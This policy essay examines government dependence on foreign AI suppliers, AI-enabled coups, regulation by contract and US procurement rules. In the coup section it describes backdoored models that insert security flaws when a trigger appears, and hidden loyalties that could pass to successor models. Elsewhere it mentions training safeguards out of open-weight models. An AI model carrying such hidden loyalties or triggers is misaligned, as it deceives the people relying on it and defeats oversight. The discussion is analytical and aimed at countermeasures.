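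The US then sanctioned the court itself on 9 October 2026. American companies may now deal with it only under an exemption or a licence from the US Treasury, and the broadest licence expires on 7 April 2027, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*. A separate Treasury licence, listed in Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), covers telecommunications and enterprise software, including services such as email, web hosting and video calls. Peter Harrell, a sanctions expert quoted in Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*, thinks the US wanted to avoid strengthening Europe's campaign for digital independence. If so, the prospect of losing European customers gave the court some protection. But the court can now use American email and web services only with permission from a government that wants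 to stop its work.

Moving to European suppliers may not be enough either. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026) reports that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, dropped its contracts with the International Criminal Court because it feared American sanctions. The court's draft budget for 2027 sets aside over €1 million to keep its computer systems running, partly by moving to services outside American jurisdiction. It adds €140,000 for advice on the move, according to CNews' *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026), which relies on the Russian state news agency TASS. The court may also draw on a €10 million contingency fund.

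Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar, told Justice Info that the sanctions slowed the prosecutor's office in the first few months but had not stopped its investigations. He was interviewed before the US sanctioned the whole court. His account is some evidence that a dependent institution can keep doing work that the supplier's government opposes. This may not hold for ministers, who can quietly drop a bill, whereas prosecutors and judges have a legal duty to pursue their cases.

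### Whether dependent governments still regulate AI companies

A country without large AI companies has less to lose from strict rules, because most of the industry's jobs and profits are elsewhere. But its government may fear that foreign companies will withhold their products or that those companies' home governments will retaliate. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies.

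The EU passed the AI Act despite relying heavily on American technology. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than 72% of Europe's cloud market, according to Christakis. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to fix a problem and, if necessary, take the model off the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

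The Commission's powers are only four months old, and it has to give companies time to respond before it penalises them. Models released before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. A lack of large fines by now would therefore be weak evidence that Europe is afraid to use its powers. The Commission's treatment of a dangerous model that European agencies use every day would be better evidence. A fine would mostly hurt the company, while a withdrawal would also interrupt the agencies' work. If dependence weakens enforcement, the Commission is likely to be more reluctant to order a withdrawal than to impose a fine.

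Britain has been more cautious. In July 2024, its government said it would seek to pass a law regulating the developers of the most powerful models, but it still has no such law. In 2025, it signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The OpenAI agreement covers possible uses of its models in public services, investment in data centres, and sharing technical information with the AI Security Institute. OpenAI is therefore a supplier, a possible investor and a company whose models the government tests. Britain's five principles for AI are not written into law, and Lyu and colleagues cite warnings that this leaves loopholes if regulators lack money or a clear mandate.

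Dependence may partly explain the missing bill. The British press reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration. Ministers also hoped AI investment would help the economy, and a dispute over copyright complicated the plans, so it's hard to tell how much reliance on American models mattered. Officials may also worry that a strict bill would end the access to new models that companies voluntarily give AISI. A law requiring access would remove that worry if the companies kept offering their models in Britain.

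The EU and Britain both rely on American AI but have chosen very different rules, so dependence doesn't determine policy by itself. Market size may matter, since an AI company would lose more by leaving the EU, with its 450 million people, than by leaving Britain.

The United Arab Emirates offers clearer evidence that access can influence a government. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a partnership that includes plans for a huge AI data centre complex. These terms concern foreign policy rather than AI safety, but the US could use the same bargaining power against a country's AI rules.

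### Domestic models, open models and local hosting

Many governments want "sovereign AI", a loose term for AI that a country can control and keep running without another country's permission. Europe has already paid for this kind of independence in satellite navigation, where it built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with the US. The US deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that.

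Training a competitive frontier model at home would be harder, because the leading models keep improving. Woodward and Rogoyski use estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and will pass $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Isambard-AI, one of Britain's main public AI supercomputers, draws about 5 megawatts.

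Better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance roughly every eight months, which helps a country that can accept an older level. On that trend, a result that took 80 units of computing power would take 10 units two years later. A determined government can therefore build something like an earlier frontier model, although the leading companies will have better models by then.

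The cheaper option is an open-weight model. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government holding the weights has a capability no supplier can withdraw. He also claims that open models have already reached frontier performance. If that is true, a government would lose little by using them.

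Open-weight models mostly protect governments from having access withdrawn, because a foreign company can't delete a copy of the weights that a ministry keeps on its own machines. But the ministry also needs enough hardware to run the model. The developer of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, recommends using at least 64 AI chips together. Most governments would have to import those chips, so part of their dependence would shift from the model to the hardware. A government that rents the chips from an American cloud company could still lose access if the US government ordered the company to cut it off.

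Future open models may be unavailable too. China could stop its companies from publishing them, and in July 2026 the US was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that governments keep their own copies of the weights instead of relying on a website or hosted service. Open models also pose a safety risk, since anyone who has the weights can train the safeguards out of them.

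Companies also sell locally hosted services as "sovereign" products. Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) is an interview with James Landay about a July report he co-wrote on this market. Nvidia offers AI data centres in more than 25 countries, OpenAI adapts its models for individual governments, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell cloud services with extra local control. Landay says these products meet real needs, such as keeping data in the country and complying with local law. But they also deepen dependence on American providers, and a country that runs its whole AI infrastructure on one provider may find it very expensive to leave.

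A customer's protection depends on the product. If an American company runs a model in a data centre in Frankfurt, the data stays in Germany, but the company must still obey an American order to stop the service. The US CLOUD Act can also require the company to hand over data it controls abroad. A fully disconnected system offers more protection because it could keep working after an order to stop the service, though it might receive no further updates or security fixes.

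A government that buys from a local company may still depend on foreign ones. The Stanford researchers found that few of the smaller companies selling sovereign AI are fully domestic, since most use Nvidia chips, American cloud partners or foreign models. In the index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, about 70% of national projects had at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. But Landay says governments that fund local start-ups can become more independent.

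The costs below are rough estimates from the same paper.

| Option | Approximate cost | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | Over $1 billion for one training run by 2027, plus the data centre | Limits on chip exports; the model soon falls behind |
| Run open or licensed models on domestic computers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Limits on chip exports; no newer open models |
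| Adapt an open model to a national language or task | Less than $10 million per model | Weaknesses in the original model remain |
| Employ people to test and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Companies or their governments refuse access to closed models |

Landay thinks governments should decide which dependencies they can accept instead of trying to remove them all. This seems sensible, but a government could use it to justify almost any contract unless it first works out which services it must be able to keep running if it loses access to foreign AI.

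### The price of using a weaker model

A government that falls back on an open model will often have to accept worse performance, but this may hardly matter for routine work such as summarising letters or sorting security alerts.

The difference is larger in cyberdefence, where a model that finds flaws before attackers do can prevent a break-in. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results of tests that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, ran on Kimi K3 in July 2026. One test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their own choosing, on about 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. Another test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished once in ten attempts, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps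 and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten.

These results contradict Grogan's claim of equal performance, at least for hacking. They may overstate the gap in ordinary use, because the testers switched off safeguards that would make the closed models refuse some requests. The tests also measured skill at breaking into systems, which isn't quite the same as skill at protecting them. Still, a defence ministry that lost access to the best models would probably find fewer of its own weaknesses.

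A country could lose access to the foreign AI tools it uses for defence while its enemies keep theirs. Criminals can use open models or pose as ordinary customers, and a hostile state may have its own frontier model.

Losing access would also weaken oversight of AI companies. If the US stopped a company from sharing its newest model with Britain, AISI could no longer check the company's safety claims, while people elsewhere could still use that model to attack British hospitals. AISI could use an open model to help write tests and grade answers, but not to find out what the withheld model could do. A weaker open model might also miss dangerous answers that were too advanced for it to grade, so AISI would need more human experts to check its grading.

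Money spent on a national model also can't be spent on other protection. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that AI-assisted attacks still mostly exploit familiar problems, such as unpatched software and default passwords. They think a country with a small budget would almost certainly gain more security today by fixing these problems than by spending the same amount on training a model.

One recommendation for important services is to have at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, plus an open-weight model that the agency can run on its own machines. In practice, the second producing country is China, and many governments won't send tax records or military plans to a Chinese company. Some may also have promised the US government not to. For these governments, the realistic fallback is the stored model, which they would have to pay for even in years when they didn't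 need it.

Such a fallback is useful only if staff practise with it. A benefits office could switch to its stored model for one day every month and count how many letters the model handles correctly. If the usual model handles 95% correctly and the stored one 75%, the office can expect its staff to deal with another 20 in every 100 letters during a cut-off. Like the backup staff that Vaintrob recommends, a working fallback could also make ministers less afraid to enforce the law against a foreign AI company.

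## How AI shifts power within and over government

A government with several approved models and a rehearsed fallback is hard for a supplier or a foreign state to pressure. It may also be harder for its own courts, legislature and citizens to restrain, partly because AI could replace officials, soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order.

### Officials who can refuse an order

Suppose a president wants an intelligence agency to build secret files on the organisers of lawful protests. Today, dozens of analysts, database staff, lawyers and managers would have to help. Any of them could refuse, or tell an inspector general or a journalist. If the plan needs 40 people and each has a 5% chance of refusing or reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 87%. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only four people, the chance falls to 19%. It would probably be even lower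 in practice, because a leader who needs only four people can pick loyal ones.

Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, give the example of a career civil servant who disclosed the first Trump administration's attempt to withhold military aid from Ukraine. The disclosure led to impeachment proceedings. Goodwin and Salem also see career officials as an early warning system for Congress, which can't foresee every problem a new technology will cause.

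AI has been described as a second wave of outsourcing. In the first, governments replaced public employees with contractors, and now AI systems may replace both. Contractors' staff could still report wrongdoing. Edward Snowden, for example, was working for a contractor when he revealed in 2013 that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. An AI system will report an unlawful order only if its developer or operator has made that possible.

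Human officials are an unreliable safeguard against misuse of power. Australian and Dutch officials applied unlawful or very harsh benefit rules for years. Officials can also obstruct lawful instructions from ministers they dislike, which weakens democratic control. An AI system trained to refuse unlawful orders might do so more consistently than a frightened junior official, and it could keep a complete record of what it was asked to do. Both benefits depend on who configures the system and who can read the record.

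Goodwin and Salem describe a danger without measuring how far it has gone. Most known use of AI in the US government is still for routine paperwork. Goodwin and Salem also overstate the evidence when they claim that research consistently finds people trusting AI recommendations over human judgement. The Dutch experiments with civil servants found no such preference. The number of jobs that AI replaces may also be a poor guide to the risk. Replacing four lawyers who review surveillance requests could remove a more important check than replacing 4,000 payroll clerks.

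### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

Kulveit and colleagues fear that states could stop needing their citizens without anyone planning it. *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in April 2025, is about deliberate attempts by a small group, or even one person, to take over a state. Coup plotters have normally needed part of the army and civil service to support them or stand aside. The three authors argue that plotters could succeed without this cooperation once AI is broadly more capable than people. They think that even established democracies would then be at risk.

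A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Suppose an army buys drones and command software that obey the chain of command. Soldiers obey it too, but they have a duty to disobey a clearly unlawful order, such as an order to fire on the legislature. If the engineers leave out an equivalent rule, the person at the top of the chain gets a force that will obey any order. He could defend each purchase as a way to save money or keep soldiers out of danger.

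Someone with access to a model's training could give it a hidden loyalty, so that it serves its customers normally until a particular moment and then acts for that person. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour, but loyalty to a person would be much more complicated to build and conceal than a response to such a simple trigger.

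Davidson and his co-authors add that a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty to its successors if it helped build them. The loyalty could also spread through other companies' products. Goodwin and Salem point out that Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon all offer Claude within products that federal agencies use. Agencies that think they have different suppliers may therefore share a hidden weakness.

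The remaining danger is exclusive access. If a few executives or senior officials had much better AI than everyone else, they could use it to plan, hack, persuade people or design weapons, and their opponents couldn't keep up. They could do this even if the model weren't loyal to anyone. Security restrictions could make exclusive access more likely, because a government that keeps a dangerous model away from everyone else may leave its own leaders as the only people able to use it.

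Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the argument relies heavily on assumptions about what AI will be able to do. A plotter would still face rival agencies, regional governments and a public that might refuse to cooperate, and some of these would have their own AI. AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader are probably the most realistic of these dangers, since a government could acquire them through a series of ordinary purchases.

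The countermeasures in *AI-Enabled Coups* include testing models for hidden loyalties, buying critical systems from several independent suppliers, and giving more than one body access to the strongest models. Davidson and his co-authors also want AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Such refusals work only if the leader who controls the system can't have them removed.

### Regulation by contract

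In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts within 180 days. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Tillipman 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, thinks this wording covers refusals built into a model as well as conditions in a contract. The General Services Administration then proposed a similar clause for civilian agencies.

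She describes the American approach as "regulation by contract". Agencies and AI companies increasingly set the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons in private deals, rather than Congress setting them in statutes. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and the public may never see the full text. When Congress passes a law, the public can usually read the bill, members vote on the record, and the law applies to every company and agency it covers. Agencies normally have to publish a draft and consider comments before making a rule. Goodwin and Salem add that rulemaking depends on career officials, while political appointees can easily dominate procurement.

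OpenAI negotiated its deal with the Pentagon in only a few days and announced it hours after Hegseth moved against Anthropic. The company published part of the wording but didn't say what type of contract it was. After users and employees objected, it announced changes by 2 March, including a promise that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. Public pressure worked in this case only because OpenAI had chosen to disclose some of the terms.

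Tillipman worries about the word "intentionally". Suppose an analyst asks the model to trace a foreign arms network, and the model also produces profiles of 300 Americans who had phoned its members. The Pentagon could argue that it never intended to watch those Americans. The promise may not protect them unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include such by-products.

The Pentagon would also be the first to interpret the laws that the agreement mentions. If OpenAI disagreed, it might have to wait months or years for a ruling. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute, and the remedy is usually money. Many military AI deals appear to be "other transactions", more flexible agreements that have a dispute procedure only if the parties write one. When a contractor such as Palantir puts the model into its own product, the important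 terms may be in a separate agreement between the contractor and the model's developer.

Withdrawing a model doesn't undo its misuse, and the developer may be unable to withdraw it. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used its legal powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it.

Technical controls could offer better protection because they can block a request before harm occurs. OpenAI says the Pentagon can use its models only through the cloud, and that the company can update the filters that check this use. But if a filter blocks a use the Pentagon considers lawful, it is unclear which part of the agreement takes priority. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he hoped the government would tolerate these controls because the company's models were good. He also expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer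 the government whatever it wanted.

The constitution and surveillance laws still apply to the government regardless of any contract's terms. Those terms matter most where the laws barely address something AI has made easy, such as combining purchased location data into a history of someone's movements.

Police use of AI raises the same problem. In June 2020, Amazon barred American police from using its face recognition software for a year, saying it hoped Congress would use the time to pass rules. Congress didn't, and in 2021 Amazon extended the ban indefinitely. Other companies kept selling such software to the police, so whether residents were subject to it depended partly on which supplier their local force used.

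### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

Goodwin and Salem think Anthropic's refusal, rather than any law, stopped the Pentagon from using Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that its own guidelines already prohibited mass surveillance and autonomous decisions to kill, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*. But a defence secretary can rewrite those guidelines, so a supplier's refusal adds some protection.

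A supplier may also know better than its customer where a model fails. If tests show that a model confuses ambulances with military trucks in one in 50 images, the supplier has a good reason to keep it out of a weapon that fires without human approval. Refusing could give a legislature time to consider the issue and would make the disagreement between supplier and customer harder to hide.

The opposing view is that an unelected company shouldn't decide what a lawful government may do. Suppose an AI company banned its customers from using its model to investigate AI companies. That would be a usage limit like any other, but few people would call it a useful check on the state. A company can also change its limits when it gets a new owner or needs money, and voters can't remove its chief executive.

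In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) say that a supplier can influence military decisions through the requests its model refuses, the updates it makes, or the threat of withdrawal. Officers may even come to want only what the model will do. Having a person approve each action doesn't fully solve this, because the model may already have determined which options that person sees.

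One proposed solution is to put replaceable models behind software that the state controls. For example, a model could suggest three targets, but state-owned software would check the suggestions against the rules, send doubtful cases to a senior officer and record everything. The model could never start an attack itself. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments, so it doesn't show how well officers would review suggestions under pressure.

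Wei and Shu's design protects the state from its supplier but leaves citizens exposed to the state, because the same department would write the rules, approve actions and keep the records. For those records to restrain anyone, a court or legislative committee would need access to them. Goodwin and Salem's long-term proposal has a similar weakness. They want career officials to build the government's own AI, which would make private companies less powerful but also remove a company's ability to refuse government requests. That seems safe only if those officials have strong legal protection against political pressure.

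A supplier's refusal is also a weak check on the government when the government can easily switch to a more willing company. Refusal is most effective when one company is far ahead of its competitors, which is also when that company's power over the government is most worrying.

Legislation could address much of both complaints. If Congress banned AI-assisted mass surveillance of Americans, "any lawful use" would exclude it. Elected representatives would have set the limit, and it would apply to every supplier. According to BGR, Senator Elissa Slotkin argues that the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic might not have happened if such limits had already been law.

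A law wouldn't end all disagreement. The Pentagon would still interpret it first, often in secret, and a court might take years to correct a mistake. Companies might also want to refuse work that Congress had allowed. Congress could let them refuse without punishment but require them to give the government enough notice to find another supplier. Representative Sam Liccardo proposed the first part, a ban on federal retaliation against technology companies that limit the use of their products to reduce risks to Americans. The proposal failed on a party-line vote in March, according to Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026).

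### Bills before Congress

Democrats introduced several bills on military AI between March and June 2026. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* compares three of them. The last row below covers the text that the Senate Armed Services Committee put into its annual defence bill, as described in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

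| Proposal | Main sponsors | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act | Elissa Slotkin | Bans AI-aided mass surveillance of Americans, lethal strikes without human authorisation, and AI launch of nuclear weapons |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Kirsten Gillibrand | Restricts AI in nuclear weapons, domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons; requires senior approval for some high-consequence actions |
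| HALO Act | Adam Schiff | Gives a designated human commander final authority over force involving AI weapons; requires records of how targets were chosen; protects whistleblowers |
| Senate committee's defence bill | Based largely on a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons | Requires human supervision, a way to stop the system and records of targeting; bans AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons |

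The committee's text has the best prospects of the four. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) notes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT's release has come through the annual defence bill. The committee's Republican majority also accepted the text. The text would create a record of failures and near misses, and write the Pentagon's existing review process for autonomous weapons into law so that a defence secretary couldn't cancel it alone.

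But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Its text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the Pentagon has used for years without defining it clearly. The new requirements for supervision and manual control make it somewhat more precise. The Arms Control Association describes the protections against domestic surveillance as less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals. This gap is important because surveillance was one of the two uses Anthropic refused.

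The House Armed Services Committee drafted its own version, which included a programme for reporting AI incidents, an update of the policy on autonomous systems and a framework for deploying new models rapidly. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had been approved only in committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). In early December, negotiators were expected to release a combined version within days, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The military AI rules could still change or disappear before the bill becomes law.

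Goodwin and Salem suggest a simpler law. Congress could bar contractors from supplying AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, or require the Pentagon to certify that it doesn't use AI for either purpose. They cite a 2019 defence law that restricted purchases from certain Chinese companies. Agencies then wrote rules to carry it out, which brought career officials and public comment back into the process.

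These bills mainly concern the Pentagon. Schiff's bill would extend some restrictions to Pentagon help for other federal agencies, but limits on city police would still have to come from other rules. International rules are some way off too. In November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" rules on autonomous weapons by 2028 but avoided committing to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*.

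### Which parts of government get AI

Supporters of adoption can reply that AI will also help the people who restrain a government. Vaintrob imagines systems that find waste or corruption and report it to the relevant congressional committees, and tools that check whether a proposed law conflicts with existing ones. Caputo has similar hopes for courts and the public.

Suppose an inspector general has to review two million records of what an agency's AI agents did. Twenty staff who each read 200 records a day would need 500 working days. An AI system could find the few thousand records that mention journalists or protest groups much faster, and staff could read those. An agency that automates its work may therefore be easier to inspect than one whose officials make decisions over the phone, if it keeps accurate records and the inspector can get them.

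Whether AI makes a government more or less accountable therefore depends a lot on who adopts it. In the US, military adoption is by far the best funded. The Pentagon already had most federal AI contracts in early 2025, by Vaintrob's estimate, and its plans have grown since. For 2027, the administration requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Meanwhile, the Pentagon proposed cutting its independent testing office's budget by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. The Senate committee wants that office to check that AI weapons work reliably in realistic conditions.

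Spending is an imperfect measure of the gap. An auditor needs far less computing power than an army, and a cheap tool could make a committee much more effective. A more useful measure would compare how long overseers take to investigate an AI system with how often the agency changes it. If an investigation takes 18 months and the agency replaces its model every six months, the auditors will always report on a system that is no longer in use.

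Congress's legal power to get information may matter more for oversight than its AI tools. Banner and Backbone, a newsletter, reports that a recent executive order requires companies with federal contracts to tell the White House when Congress asks about that work. If the report is right, the administration could learn about an inquiry early and press the company to say less. Even excellent AI would help a committee little if the company withheld the contract.

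Congress will soon have more reason to use its powers. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that they have promised intense oversight of Pentagon contracting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. From January they can demand documents and testimony without Republican votes. They will still be well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a presidential veto, so they may find it easier to expose how the Pentagon uses AI than to restrict it.

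If Congress and its auditors adopt more AI, they should avoid relying only on the model that the agency uses. A shared model would be easier to approve and to connect to the agency's records. But if it had a hidden loyalty, or merely tended to overlook one kind of abuse, the auditors could miss the same things the agency's staff had missed.

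## How the timing and terms of adoption change the risk

A third view of public-sector adoption is that the conditions under which a government adopts AI matter more than how much it uses. For example, a government can require auditors to use a different model from the agency they inspect without reducing its use of AI. Consider two ministries that each automate half of their casework with the same system. One tests the system for two years, keeps the right to inspect it and trains staff to take over if it fails. The other buys it in a month, after a scandal, on the supplier's standard terms. The second ministry would be in much more trouble if the system started making mistakes.

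### Does slow adoption lead to a rush?

Vaintrob thinks a government that adopts AI slowly now will probably adopt it in a hurry later. Pressure to automate builds until a crisis or an impatient president makes agencies cut corners. Those agencies would also deploy more dangerous systems, since later models will be more capable and better able to act without supervision. An agency that starts early can learn from small mistakes and use some of the time it saves to manage AI well.

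Dickens found this plausible but objected that she was speculating without evidence. He also asked why a conspicuous failure would make an agency want more AI. Vaintrob replied that she meant failures of the old way of working. For example, foreign hackers might break into government systems and embarrass the administration into modernising them quickly, or a terrorist attack might reveal that an agency had reacted too slowly. She said this was one of the points she was more confident about, but added no evidence.

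There is some evidence that governments drop their usual safeguards in a crisis. Britain's National Audit Office found that by the end of July 2020 the government had awarded £18 billion of pandemic contracts, £10.5 billion of it without competition. This suggests that an agency buying AI in an emergency may not compare suppliers or bargain over terms. Much of the money went on protective equipment, however, so it is weak evidence of how well a rushed AI system would work.

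It is much less clear that early adoption would prevent the rush. A government that has used AI in its tax office for ten years could still rush it into border control within two weeks of an attack. Vaintrob concedes that steady adoption could make officials less alert to the risks, or make them want more automation than they can safely handle.

A government could also prepare to adopt AI in a rush without adopting much of it first. Vaintrob suggests standby teams of outside experts that agencies could borrow in an emergency, written procedures for installing AI quickly, and continuous testing of the products an agency might need. She presents these as a precaution in case adoption stays slow, but they also weaken the case for hurrying now, because they provide some of the benefits of experience with little dependency. Outside experts would still be slower than staff who already knew the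 agency's databases.

She adds that safeguards have to be easy to follow, because an agency in a crisis will drop burdensome ones when it needs them most.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The Collingridge dilemma makes early adoption look riskier. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote of new technologies in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, change has become expensive and slow.

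Suppose a benefits office starts using AI to read medical letters, and three years later researchers discover that the model understates illnesses described in poor English. By then the office has redesigned its forms around the model, moved its experienced readers to other jobs and shut down the old database. It could have chosen differently at the start, but nobody knew about the flaw then.

Waiting wouldn't necessarily have helped, because some harms only appear when people use a system. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy and cheap to correct. Small trials fit this advice, but they can miss rare problems. If a flaw affects one claim in 20,000, a trial of 2,000 claims has only about a 10% chance of including at least one affected claim. A full system that handles two million claims would harm about 100 people.

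Vaintrob and Collingridge both favour learning from use before the stakes are high. They differ over whether an agency that starts small can stay free to stop using AI, which depends on the contracts it signs and the staff it keeps.

### Fast and gradual deployments

In early 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team set up by President Trump, used AI to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. A presidential order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer whom DOGE had placed at the department, quickly wrote a tool that sent contracts to a general-purpose OpenAI model and asked which were "munchable", meaning the department could do without them.

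ProPublica obtained the code and found serious errors. The tool sent the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, which often left out most of the document. The model valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth about $35,000. The tool labelled over 2,000 contracts "munchable". ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of these, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research.

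Lavingia said that other people checked the flagged contracts, so it's unclear how many cancellations the tool caused. He also said he would never recommend that anyone run his code and simply follow its output.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025, ahead of schedule. The next month, FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had cited studies that didn't exist. The agency said that staff didn't have to use it. These cases support Vaintrob's claim that rushed adoption is dangerous, but they fit badly with her claim that slow adoption causes the rush. Veterans Affairs and the health department, which includes the FDA, were already among the agencies that listed the most AI uses, so some of their offices evidently rushed even though others had experience with AI.

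Britain's Department for Business and Trade moved more slowly. It gave 1,000 staff licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant from October to December 2024, then published an evaluation in August 2025. Most users were satisfied, and those who used Copilot to summarise reports did so faster and better than colleagues without it. Copilot users were slower and less accurate at analysing data in spreadsheets, and although they made slides faster, the slides were worse. The evaluation found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive.

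This is useful to know before paying for thousands more licences, and ending the trial would have cost little. But a three-month trial of an office assistant, in which many users were volunteers, can't show what happens when staff rely on AI for years. It also isn't a fair comparison with a tool for cancelling contracts. GenAI.mil spread through the Pentagon much faster than Copilot did through the British department, but no comparable failure has become public, perhaps because staff use it mostly for routine work.

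The mistakes at Veterans Affairs came mainly from a lack of testing. If Lavingia had run his tool on 50 contracts whose values he already knew, he would probably have noticed the $34 million error within an hour. Even a fairly quick deployment can include a test like that, and a slow schedule doesn't guarantee one.

### American rules on buying AI

The White House's budget office, OMB, issued two memoranda in April 2025. One of them, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. According to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation*, accountability for AI follows agencies' existing technology procedures, to avoid extra bureaucracy. For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

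OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) tells agencies buying AI to avoid "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". Their licences should prevent lock-in, and they should keep access to whatever they need to run and monitor a system for as long as they need it. Before buying, they should test the product in realistic conditions and look for anything that would make it expensive to leave. The memorandum applies to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, and to renewals after that date.

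The government's main rule against lock-in does not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI bought as part of a national security system. This exemption almost certainly covered Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, which was the government's most difficult case of lock-in.

The government's purchasing agency, GSA, has since written contract terms that bind suppliers directly. It issued its AI clause on 28 September 2026, and the clause took effect on 19 October. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause is a "class deviation", which GSA can use immediately and which remains policy until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a formal regulation after public comment. The clause covers purchases where a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It also overrides the supplier's own commercial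 terms, as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains.

The clause came more than a year after the $1 offers, when agencies had already placed orders covering millions of staff. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts but do not have to. Collingridge would have predicted roughly this. Suppliers had also had time to organise, and after industry criticism GSA dropped a proposed ban on foreign AI components and narrowed the range of contracts that the clause covers. But GSA also expanded agencies' power to suspend a model. The June draft let them suspend it until its supplier fixed a problem, whereas the final clause lets them suspend it at any time.

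### Taking data and models to a new supplier

Data portability means a customer can take its information to another supplier in a usable form. Under the GSA clause, suppliers must support the export of government data in open or standard formats and avoid restrictions that would seriously hinder a move, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). A benefits office could presumably take its uploaded letters, its prompts and the model's past answers, so a new supplier wouldn't have to start from nothing. Portability doesn't reduce the other work of switching, such as testing the new model.

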